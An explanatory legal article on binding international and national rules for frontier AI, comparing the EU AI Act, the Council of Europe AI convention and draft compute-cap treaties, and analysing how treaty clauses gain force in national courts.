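# Binding international rules on frontier AI: their force in national law and how states withdraw

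## What binding rules on frontier AI exist, and how international and national law meet

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of developing them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Researchers, public figures and some of the companies' executives have warned that the systems could cause catastrophic harm. Some of them want states to agree to limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model, require models to pass certain tests, and stop certain lines of research.

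An agreement of that kind would raise two legal problems that long predate AI. A government has to turn its promise to other governments into rules that its own companies, officials and courts follow. It also has to keep those rules in force when a later parliament or president wants to end them, or leave the agreement lawfully.

As of late 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of frontier models. The closest equivalents are an EU regulation that imposes duties on the developers of the largest models, a Council of Europe convention that has not entered into force, several political declarations, and a few draft treaties written by researchers. These differ greatly in legal force.

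### Treaties, supranational rules and political commitments

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or with international organisations, that binds under international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the minutes of a 1990 meeting in Doha bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's foreign minister insisted that he had never meant to sign a treaty. The judges relied on the text of the minutes, which recorded commitments.

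A supranational rule comes from a body above the state and binds within the state without a further national act. For example, once the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt an EU regulation, it becomes law in France and Poland on the date it specifies, without a vote in either country's parliament.

A political commitment is a declaration or accord that its signatories do not intend to be legally binding. A government that breaks one may damage its reputation, but no court can enforce the commitment. Two examples from 2026 are the Delhi Declaration, from the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development".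 The accord could not have been a treaty because the parties on one side are companies.

The US–China dialogue is a harder case, because both sides are states and could have made a treaty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the arrangement at the end of Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both announcements described a forum "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for warning each other of incidents. These commitments to exchange views and set up a phone line do not limit either country's training runs. The governments issued separate statements and did not agree on a name for the technology, though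 China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Not much has followed since October. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November as saying that the dialogue existed, that the two sides were still establishing the incident channel, and that he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the US had yet to publish its own account. Trump spoke against global AI regulation the same day, according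 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

In September 2026, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, they want mandatory testing, reporting of serious incidents between governments, and a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. The call is a non-binding political commitment, and it does not appear to have led to treaty negotiations by late November.

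Political commitments can still give states reason to make binding law. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, pointed out that neither government can warn the other about an incident it has not heard of. Each would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before it is escalated. Even a hotline would therefore push both countries towards binding national rules if it is to work. The Tribune complains that nobody has yet defined an AI incident, whereas in 1963 Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

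### The EU AI Act

The strongest binding rules on frontier models are in Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. It has a separate chapter for "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

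The Act places heavier duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, it presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations, each a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, used to train the model. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category on other grounds, and can change the threshold.

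Under Article 55 the provider of a model in this tier must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluations, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers that sell in the EU have the same duties wherever they are based.

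The EU AI Act does not cap training compute, so a developer may train a model at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP and sell it in Europe if it evaluates the model, mitigates its risks and reports as required. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that trains a very large model and keeps it for internal use outside Europe has few obligations under the Act. Anyone who thinks the danger arises during training or inside the laboratory will see this as a large gap.

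The Act is still well ahead of AI rules elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The EU's powers under the Act are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether it will use them against a large developer. The paper cites the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who regards enforcement of the Act as politically fragile and points to repeated delays in its implementation.

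### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The 46 members drafted the treaty with the EU and non-member states including the United States, Canada and Japan.

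On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories to the convention and one ratification, by the EU. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has not signed in its own name. Some web pages wrongly report that the convention has been in force since 2025. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gives 1 November 2025 as the date and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified.

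A state that signs a treaty expresses support for its text, but it consents to be bound only when it ratifies, which often requires its parliament's approval. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members such as Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

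The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October 2026, the day after the database entry, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

Until then, the signatories still have some obligations. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs treaties. Under this article, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Portfolio also reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the present situation "expressive hard law". The agreement has the form of a treaty, but for now it mainly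 signals where governments stand. Signing has already earned them credit for supporting human-rights-based AI rules, while requiring little domestic legislation.

Once in force, the convention would require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on transparency, accountability, privacy and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Article 16 also requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, including testing before first use where appropriate. The parties would also have to consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They would report to a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

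For frontier AI, the convention's exclusions matter more than its duties. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention applies in full to public authorities, but each party can choose whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected these exemptions to limit the convention's effectiveness. The convention sets no training-compute threshold, and the Council of Europe calls it technology-neutral.

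The EU made its choice about private companies in a declaration attached to its ratification, where it undertook to apply the convention's principles to private actors by implementing the AI Act. The convention will therefore affect developers in Europe mostly through that regulation, which the EU had already adopted and would enforce even without the convention.

### Draft agreements that would cap training

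Actual limits on training appear only in drafts, which bind nobody. An early one is Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Its main provision would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of computing power. It is now mostly of historical interest, because it wrote the compute cap as a treaty text.

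The fullest current draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that has long argued that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an example agreement with a commentary on each article. The agreement aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk, while leaving today's AI applications available. The United States and China would lead it and form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would inspect facilities, track chips and update the agreement's thresholds.

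According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would prohibit any training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would require a report to the technical body, approval and continuous monitoring.

To support these thresholds, the hardware rule bars a party from leaving more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Sixteen such chips cost roughly 500,000 dollars in 2025 and are about what a well-funded university laboratory has in its cluster. On a rough calculation, assuming about 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks but would need around five years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore pass the reporting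 threshold undetected, but could hardly reach the threshold for the general ban.

| Training compute | Rule | Legal status in late 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | Proposal | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft | Proposal | Ban on post-training |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Proposal | Ban on all training |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Law in force | Presumption of systemic risk; evaluation and incident duties |
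| 10^26 FLOP | California's Senate Bill 53 | State law in force | Definition of "frontier model"; duties on catastrophic risk and safety incidents |

The draft's ban begins at a tenth of the compute at which the AI Act's heavier duties start. It would have covered models that were already some way behind the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. They defend the low threshold by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that better algorithms get more out of the same compute every year. They also call their numbers guesses that need further study, and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. MIRI outlines a path in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber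 attacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin to track AI chips and research at home. They would then set up secure communication channels between their officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and would agree to binding limits only after that. The incident channel agreed in 2026 resembles one piece of the second stage, but neither government has published anything that commits it to the rest.

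Under Article I of the draft, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. The parties are states, not the companies that train the models, so whether the ban reaches those companies depends on what each state does domestically.

### Two planes of law

International law and national law are separate systems, and the same facts can lead to different legal results in each. The starting point in international law is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, with a narrow exception for a state whose consent manifestly violated a fundamental rule of that law about who may conclude treaties. China is a party to the Convention. The United States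 signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

Neither article governs how a national judge decides a case. Her authority comes from her country's constitution, which may require her to apply a statute that breaches a treaty.

The case of José Medellín shows that an international ruling can bind a state under international law even when the state's own courts cannot enforce it. Texas had sentenced Medellín, a Mexican national, to death, and its police had not told him of his treaty right to contact the Mexican consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his conviction and those of fifty other Mexicans. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court accepted that this ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that American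 courts could not enforce it without an act of Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August. The following January the International Court found that the United States had breached its obligations.

A compute cap could raise the same problem as consular rights. A state might ratify a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, and its parliament might later license a company to train at 10^25. The state would breach the treaty once the run passed 10^24 FLOP, and other parties could hold it responsible. But the company may be acting lawfully under the only law its local court can apply.

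How wide this gap can be depends first on how a country's constitution treats treaties. In a monist system, a ratified treaty is itself national law. In the Netherlands, for example, Article 93 of the constitution gives binding force to treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone, once the government has published them, and Dutch courts apply them without waiting for a statute. In a dualist system, a treaty has domestic force only through a statute. The United Kingdom signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but Parliament had to pass the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 to make it a crime under British law for a person to produce or possess chemical weapons. Many countries mix the two approaches.

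An international or EU rule has direct effect if a national court can apply it as it stands. US law calls such a treaty provision self-executing. The classic case is *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), in which a Dutch company challenged a customs duty of 8 per cent, up from 3 per cent, on a chemical it had imported from Germany. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community forbade member states to raise such duties. The Dutch government argued that this was a matter between states, but the European Court of Justice held that the company could rely on the prohibition in a Dutch court. A rule has direct effect only if its wording is suitable, and courts examine that wording closely. The Council of Europe convention's repeated instruction to "adopt or maintain measures" is plainly aimed at legislatures.

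Priority, which EU lawyers call primacy, is the rule that a treaty or supranational norm prevails over a conflicting national law, including a later one. The European Court of Justice established it for Community law in *Costa v ENEL* (1964), a year after *Van Gend en Loos*. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, had refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire because he believed that Italy had breached the treaty at issue in *Van Gend en Loos* when it nationalised the power industry in 1962. The Italian government argued that the nationalisation law prevailed because it came later than the law that approved the treaty. This is the last-in-time rule, under which the later of two norms of equal rank prevails. The court rejected it for Community law, reasoning that rules which any member could override by a later statute would not be common rules.

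A provision can have direct effect without priority over national law. In the United States, courts apply a self-executing treaty provision as law, but a later act of Congress displaces it. The AI Act has both direct effect and priority where its wording is precise enough. If a member state later passed a law exempting its national AI champion from the evaluation duty in Article 55, its courts would have to refuse to apply the exemption. If the duty came only from an ordinary treaty, judges in many countries would have to apply the exemption.

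## Writing a rule that a national court can apply

Negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI would have to decide whom each rule addresses. They could require each state to achieve a result, require it to pass a law, or write a rule for the developers themselves.

The words "prohibits and prevents" in Article I of the MIRI draft require each party to achieve a result by any means it chooses, such as licences, criminal law or control of chips. This wording suits states with different legal systems, and the other parties can hold a state responsible for a prohibited training run on its territory whatever laws it has passed. But it gives a judge little to apply to a company, because it does not specify what the company must do.

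The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to enact penal legislation to that end. National legislators can then write the offence in terms their own courts know, and other governments can check whether the statute exists. Until legislators pass that statute, the treaty places no duty on companies that a court could enforce.

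Article 55 of the EU AI Act lists what "providers" of the largest models "shall" do, so the same words bind all these developers from the same day. Negotiators who want a treaty to bind developers directly have to write as precisely as national legislators do, and some governments will refuse a text that bypasses their parliaments.

### The European tests

The provision at issue in *Van Gend en Loos* required member states to "refrain from introducing" new customs duties and from raising existing ones. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) records that the Belgian, German and Dutch governments denied that the provision gave importers any rights. Karl Roemer, the Advocate General who advised the judges, also thought it imposed an obligation only on states.

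The judges disagreed. They found "a clear and unconditional prohibition", in a passage that the case summary *Van Gend En Loos v Administratie Der Belastingen* reproduces. It required states only to refrain from acting, and no state had reserved the right to pass a law first. A national judge could apply it by comparing the duty in force when the treaty took effect with the current duty. The importer put the earlier duty at 3 per cent and the tax authority put it at 10 per cent under another tariff heading, but courts routinely settle such factual disputes.

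Lawyers now usually state the test as whether a provision is clear, precise and unconditional. The court soon applied it less strictly. In *Lütticke* (1966) it accepted that a duty to act could meet the test, because the deadline had passed and states had no discretion left. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976) it enforced an equal-pay article against an airline that paid its stewardesses less than its stewards, although the article was addressed to member states. *Defrenne* matters for AI because a compute cap would burden a company, as the equal-pay article did, whereas Van Gend en Loos had used its treaty right to resist a tax.

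When the EU has made a treaty with outside states, the European Court of Justice also asks whether the treaty binds the EU, and whether the treaty's nature and structure allow individuals to rely on it. The leading case is *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber), Case C-308/06* (2008), known as *Intertanko* after the association of tanker owners that brought it. Intertanko and other shipping bodies challenged an EU directive that required penalties for pollution caused by serious negligence, arguing that it conflicted with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and with Marpol, a convention on pollution from ships.

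The judges ruled without comparing the texts. The European Community had not joined Marpol, so Marpol did not bind it, even though the directive incorporated some of Marpol's rules. The Law of the Sea Convention did bind the Community, but according to a press release from the European Court of Justice, it does not contain rules "intended to apply directly and immediately to individuals". According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, the court reasoned that a ship enjoys freedom of navigation through its link with the state whose flag it flies, and that its owners have no such right of their own.

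An AI treaty could fail for the same reason. The MIRI draft gives most of its rights and duties to states, inspectors and an Executive Council, so EU judges might class it with the Law of the Sea Convention no matter how exact its numbers are. But in a 2004 case, the court let a French fishermen's association rely on a protocol to a Mediterranean pollution treaty against the power company EDF. EDF's hydroelectric station was discharging fresh water into a saltwater lagoon, the Étang de Berre, and the protocol required a permit for such discharges. The fishermen could rely on this requirement even though national authorities had discretion over whether to grant the permit. A rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a permit has the same form.

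### *Medellín v. Texas* and the American test

American courts ask whether the President who negotiated a treaty and the Senate that approved it meant it to operate as law without a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court looked for the answer mainly in the treaty's text, and cited two of its early cases about land grants under an 1819 treaty with Spain. In 1829 it had read the English version, under which the grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", as a promise that Congress would pass a law. Four years later it saw the Spanish version, concluded that the treaty confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself", and applied it directly. An AI treaty in English and Chinese would need wording that has the same effect in both languages.

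Police in Houston arrested Medellín in June 1993 for the murder of two teenage girls, and he confessed within hours. He first invoked his right to consular help under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations after losing the appeal against his conviction. The Texas courts held that this was too late.

Mexico then took the United States to the International Court of Justice. Both countries had accepted its jurisdiction through an optional protocol to the convention. The court's 2004 judgment, known as *Avena*, let the United States carry out the 51 reviews "by means of its own choosing", but required them regardless of state rules about late claims. In February 2005 President George W. Bush stated in a memorandum that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A week later his government gave notice that it was leaving the protocol.

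Medellín lost again in the Texas courts and went to the Supreme Court, where he argued that the treaties behind *Avena* were already "the supreme Law of the Land" under the US Constitution. Six of the nine justices ruled against him. The duty to obey the International Court comes from Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions. Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise of future action by governments, and noted that the article does not use "shall" or "must". The Charter's only remedy against a state that refuses is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He reasoned that this veto would be useless if American courts had to enforce the judgments automatically.

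President Bush's memorandum did not help Medellín either. The majority held that only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote for the three dissenters, thought the majority was wrong to look for the answer in the treaty's text. States with very different constitutions sign the same treaty, so its text will often not address domestic effect. In 1796 the court let a British creditor recover a wartime debt under the peace treaty with Britain, even though a Virginia statute stood in the way and Congress had passed no law to carry out that provision of the treaty. Breyer wanted judges to weigh the subject and context of each provision. Roberts replied that senators would then never know what they were voting for. The majority's approach is the safer guide for a drafter, because a text that satisfies it would probably satisfy Breyer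 too.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result but thought the case closer than Roberts did, gave examples of clearer wording. Under an annex to the Law of the Sea Convention, decisions of its seabed chamber "shall be enforceable in the territories of the States Parties" in the same way as judgments of their highest courts. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, by contrast, governments only "undertake to adopt" legislative and other measures. Stevens placed "undertakes to comply" between the two.

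The United States still owed Mexico the reviews. In July 2008 the International Court ordered it to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others while the court considered a new request from Mexico. A bill to implement *Avena* stalled in Congress, and Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. The following January the International Court found that the United States had breached the July order. It also confirmed that the United States still had to review the other cases, but Texas executed another of the 51, Humberto Leal García, in 2011. In Oklahoma, by contrast, the governor had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, also named in *Avena*, in 2004 and cited the treaty among his reasons. A government can comply with a treaty that its courts cannot enforce, but compliance is then a political choice.

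Even a well-worded rule may not be self-executing, because the Senate can declare it not self-executing when consenting to the treaty. It did so in 1992 for the first 27 articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

### A compute ceiling, an evaluation duty and a research ban

The table compares AI rules from a regulation in force, a convention that is not yet in force, and a private draft.

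| Rule | Whom it addresses | What a judge could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption, AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | Applies to models; duties fall on providers | Total training compute | Not a ceiling |
| Compute ceiling, MIRI draft, Article IV | States | Compute of each run | Counts runs separately |
| Evaluation, AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers | Whether any evaluation took place | Quality depends on outside standards |
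| Testing, Council of Europe convention, Article 16 (not in force) | States | Whether the state has some measures | "Where appropriate" |
| Research ban, MIRI draft, Article VIII | States | Very little before classification | Vague terms; needs a further decision |

A compute ceiling comes closest to the customs rule in *Van Gend en Loos*, because a judge again compares two numbers. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and a ban could use the same formula. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a developer training a model on 1,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation would reach it in about 29 days. The developer's logs would show how many chips ran and for how long. Experts might put utilisation anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent, which would place the breach between day 23 and day 39. A three-month run would exceed the limit on any of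 these estimates.

The unit also needs a definition. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less exact. Scher and colleagues count operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the count by switching formats. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, and on a literal reading of that definition, a training run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would use no FLOP.

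The MIRI ceiling also has a loophole, because its limits apply to each run separately. Twenty successive post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP add up to 1.8 × 10^24, but none exceeds the post-training limit of 10^23. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but if they approved them all, a court would struggle to find a breach. The AI Act avoids this problem by using the word "cumulative".

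Article IV also addresses states, since each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" the training. After *Defrenne*, EU judges might apply even a clause addressed to states to a company, provided the treaty passed the *Intertanko* test. American judges would probably read "agrees to" much as they read "undertakes to", and wait for Congress to legislate.

Article 55 clearly places the evaluation duty on the provider, who must "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A court could easily establish that a provider had done no evaluation. If the provider had run some tests and a claimant called them inadequate, the judge would need a standard to measure them against. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, supplies part of that standard. Article 55 also does not specify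 when the provider must do the evaluation. Only recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions evaluation before a model first reaches the market. A treaty meant to require testing before release should state that requirement in the rule itself.

Only the Commission enforces these duties, so Article 55 would come before a national court mainly in private lawsuits. In *Muñoz* (2002), the European Court of Justice allowed a grape producer to sue a competitor for breaching EU rules on the labelling of table grapes. A developer might similarly try to sue a rival that skipped its evaluations, but no court appears to have decided whether it could.

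No court could enforce the Council of Europe convention's testing duty against a developer. Article 16 requires states to "adopt or maintain measures" and calls for testing only "where appropriate", so a judge cannot tell from it which systems need which tests. Under Article 3, each party declares how it will deal with private companies. The EU declared that it would apply the AI Act. When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" without specifying them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. Even once the convention is in force for Ukraine, a judge there will have to apply whatever legislation its parliament has enacted.

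Courts would find the research ban the hardest of the three kinds of rule to apply. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. A researcher often learns how much a new method helps only after trying it. Small savings also add up. Fourteen methods that each save 5 per cent of the compute would together halve it, though each may look harmless alone, and a judge would have no principled way to decide which of them was dramatic.

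The ban also depends on a later decision by a division of the Coalition Technical Body, which would class restricted research as "controlled" or "banned" and could move the boundary. Until the division classed the research, a court could not know which projects were banned. Scher and colleagues want an agency to make these decisions, as one does for nuclear secrets in the United States. The article's restriction on designing "more performant or more efficient AI chips" is more exact, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and power use.

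A published list of banned techniques, like the schedules of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would give researchers fair warning and judges a rule to apply. But it would also show anyone outside the agreement which techniques look most promising. Constitutional objections to research bans would remain even if the list were clear.

### Definitions, annexes and penalties

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No court could establish that a model still in training meets this definition. The draft therefore provides that unauthorised development above the limits in Article IV "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A licensing authority could apply that assumption. But in a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove intent, and a defendant with no chance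 to rebut the assumption could invoke the presumption of innocence.

Several other definitions are unfinished. Bracketed notes refer to annexes, not yet written, that would define "AI chips" exactly, list the chip-making equipment and set out how inspectors monitor a run. That is normal in a first draft, and Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to supply the details. But if the treaty entered into force without them, a defendant could argue that the rule was incomplete.

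A rule can also be precise about conduct but leave out who is responsible for it. Under Article IV, training runs above 10^22 FLOP "require explicit approval" from American and Chinese inspectors. The duty to obtain it could fall on the developer, the cloud company that rents out the chips, or the government. If a Canadian company trains a model on rented chips in Norway without approval, a court has to know whom to hold liable.

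Article IV sets no penalty for exceeding the ceiling. Article IX requires each party to enact penalties, but only for restricted research. A judge might be able to order a company to stop a run, but could not fine the company without some other legal basis.

Criminal punishment nearly always requires a national statute. In 2004 the European Court of Justice considered an Austrian investigation, requested by Rolex, into counterfeit goods passing through the country. An EU regulation prohibited the transit, but Austrian criminal law might not have covered it. The court held that if Austrian law did not, Austria could not punish anyone for the transit, even though this gap would breach EU law. American law is similar. In 1925 a federal judge in Connecticut held that treaties do not enact a nation's criminal law. The case concerned a British schooner that had sold liquor off the coast during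 Prohibition.

### One clause redrafted

The central clause of Miotti's treaty has several of these defects. Under its Article II, "each State Party undertakes to prohibit" the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. A version that a court could apply might read:

> 1. No person may use more than 10^24 floating-point operations to train an AI model. For a model that existed when this treaty entered into force, the limit is 10^23 further operations.
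> 2. The count covers every operation that anyone performs, at any numerical precision and in any number of runs, to train the model or an earlier model whose parameters it inherits.
> 3. "Person" includes companies, universities and public authorities. Paragraph 1 binds whoever directs the training and whoever knowingly supplies the chips for it.
> 4. Paragraphs 1 to 3 apply as law in the territory of each Party from the day this treaty enters into force for that Party, without further legislation. On the national authority's application, a court shall order a person who breaches paragraph 1 to stop.
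> 5. Within six months of that day, each Party shall make intentional breach of paragraph 1 a criminal offence. No court may punish a breach that took place before the offence became law.

"No person may" replaces "undertakes to prohibit", the kind of phrase that the majority in *Medellín* read as a promise to act later. The new clause covers only training. The original ban on possession would apply to anyone who had downloaded an open model such as gpt-oss-120B, so it would need a separate article with its own exceptions.

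The figure is now in the clause itself, whereas Miotti's conference of the parties would review the threshold at least once a year. A defendant can no longer dispute which figure applied on a given day. But changing it requires a treaty amendment, which could be too slow if better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous. The clause's second sentence uses MIRI's lower limit for existing models, many of which used more than 10^24 FLOP in training.

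Paragraph 2 stops a developer from evading the rule by splitting a run, switching to 8-bit arithmetic or presenting a modified model as a new one. It counts an 8-bit and a 32-bit operation alike, which is crude but leaves less for experts to dispute. Paragraph 3 identifies who is responsible, including the state's own laboratories. The word "knowingly" protects a cloud company whose customer has lied about the job.

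Paragraph 4 states that the rule applies to persons directly and without a statute, to address the problems raised in *Intertanko* and *Medellín*. It names an authority to bring the case because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, American courts generally presume that even a self-executing treaty gives private people no right to sue. Paragraph 5 leaves the offence and the sentence to national legislators, who have to write them anyway. Until they do, a court can stop a run but cannot imprison anyone for it.

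Some countries would still need more than this text. British courts could not apply paragraph 4 until Parliament passed an Act, and the US Senate could approve the treaty with a declaration that it is not self-executing.

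## Bringing the agreement into national law and finding its rank

The redrafted clause would bind nobody until states ratified its treaty. Each state's constitution determines who must approve ratification and how the treaty ranks in national law, meaning which national laws it overrides and which override it. If a training cap ranks with ordinary statutes, national courts will apply it only until the legislature passes a conflicting law.

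The United States and China matter most here, because a cap that left out either country would achieve little.

### Three ways for the United States to consent

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the President can make a treaty if two thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The President sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on it. American lawyers use the word "treaty" only for agreements made this way, but the other two kinds of agreement are also treaties under international law.

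A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, and its successor with Mexico and Canada in 2020. Congress can approve such an agreement after the President has negotiated it, or authorise a class of agreements in advance, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did for nuclear cooperation. That Act set detailed conditions and required the President to put each agreement before a committee of Congress for thirty days before it took effect. Congress could write a similar statute for AI, but no current law appears to authorise a President to accept limits on training.

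The President makes a sole executive agreement without any vote, either to carry out an earlier treaty or under his own constitutional powers. This route would suit an incident hotline but not a training cap, because a President cannot create a criminal offence or spend public money without Congress.

Congress may not hear of such a deal promptly. The Cato Institute's Molly Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The review found that the State Department reported 311 unclassified agreements and significant non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late. Non-binding instruments made under military or intelligence powers are exempt from reporting, and an AI hotline between defence ministries might fall under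 that exemption.

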